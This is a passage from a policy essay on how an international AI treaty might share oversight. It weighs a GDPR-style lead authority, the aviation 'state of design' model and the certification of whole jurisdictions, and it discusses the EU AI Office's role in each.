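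The AI Act reduces this danger inside the EU by requiring providers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it does not require them to tell Australia. A treaty could make each party forward any report to all the others within 24 hours and state within a week whether it would investigate. The other parties would then see if one had failed to respond. This would take little effort, although governments would want to leave out details that could help attackers.

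### A lead authority

When a data protection case crosses borders within the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives the lead to one regulator, the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. Ireland's authority leads for Meta, Google and TikTok. The lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities decides by vote.

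An AI treaty could likewise name a lead authority for each developer. Other governments would send their complaints to that authority, and the developer would answer one set of questions instead of a separate set from each government.

The main objection is that the lead authority is in the country with the most to lose from being strict. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, first complained in 2013 about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. The Irish authority did not want to fine the company, by then called Meta, but the board overruled it, and in May 2023 the authority imposed a fine of 1.2 billion euros.

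The same problem would be worse under a treaty. The lead authority for OpenAI and Anthropic would be American, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a board that could outvote it. The parties would also have no common court, like the Court of Justice, to enforce the board's decision.

The model works better within Europe, where the AI Office already fills most of this role for general-purpose models. A mixed agreement could make the office the single European contact for incidents involving companies and require it to pass on any case for which a member state was responsible. The treaty should also copy the data protection rule that lets another authority take urgent measures for up to three months, in case the lead authority does nothing.

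### The state of design

Since the Chicago Convention of 1944, aviation has divided responsibility between the country that builds an aircraft and the countries that use it. Under the convention's technical annexes, the state of design approves a type of aircraft and stays responsible for it afterwards. If it discovers a fault, it must inform every state where airlines have registered aircraft of that type. The state of registry certifies each aircraft and can ground it. The country where an accident happens normally investigates, and the state of design may take part.

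Under the same arrangement for AI, the country where a developer designs and trains a model would approve it, collect fault reports and warn other countries. The United States would have owed Australia a warning after the Medicare breach. The duty would not depend on where the company sold the model, so it would avoid the AI Act's market limit.

Only states can join the Chicago Convention, so all the EU member states are parties but the EU is not. Under an EU regulation, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, carries out the member states' tasks as states of design. An AI treaty open only to states could work the same way for commercial models, with the AI Office doing the technical work and the member states answering for it to treaty partners. The EU would still have to authorise the member states to join, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty.

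The main objection is that other states come to depend on the state of design, which may be too close to its manufacturer. The American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the type on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, but the American regulator waited until 13 March. EASA then did its own review and let the aircraft fly again in Europe two months after the American regulator had cleared it.

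Other states could close their airspace to an aircraft they considered unsafe. They could not keep out an AI agent this way, because a model banned in Europe could still reach European computers from a server in America. Developers also release new versions every few weeks, while an aircraft type stays in service for decades. And when a company publishes its weights and others modify them, it is hard to tell in which country the resulting model was designed.

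These differences make the state of design poorly suited to provide oversight alone. Its duty to warn other states would still be worth copying, because such a duty would fix much of what went wrong in Australia.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's own regulator enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods containing or made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs. The proposal borrows from aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

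Only this remedy, of the three, puts pressure on a state that stays outside the treaty. It also fits Europe's practice of leaving enforcement to national authorities, because an international body would check each authority before anything went wrong.

The main objection is that the pressure would not work against the United States, the country that matters most. If it refused to join, certified countries would have to give up American models and a large share of the products whose makers use them. Washington's June order cut off two models for less than three weeks, and more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, the German Marshall Fund reports. Few governments would choose to impose a longer ban on themselves. Customs officers also could not tell which imported goods a forbidden model had helped to design.

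The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a model with both kinds of user would again fall partly outside it.

In Europe, the organisation would also have to decide whether to certify the EU or each member state. A single EU certificate would hide any member state that had no working inspectorate. With 27 certificates, France might have to refuse AI products from an uncertified Greece, which EU law on the free movement of goods and services would normally forbid.

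A mixed agreement offers a way to split the certificate. The organisation could assess the AI Office on how it supervises models and each member state on how it inspects data centres. If Greece failed, no company could carry out a large training run there until it passed, but Greek exports would not be affected. An EU law would have to impose the restriction on training, and the AI Office could enforce it against developers wherever in Europe they were based.
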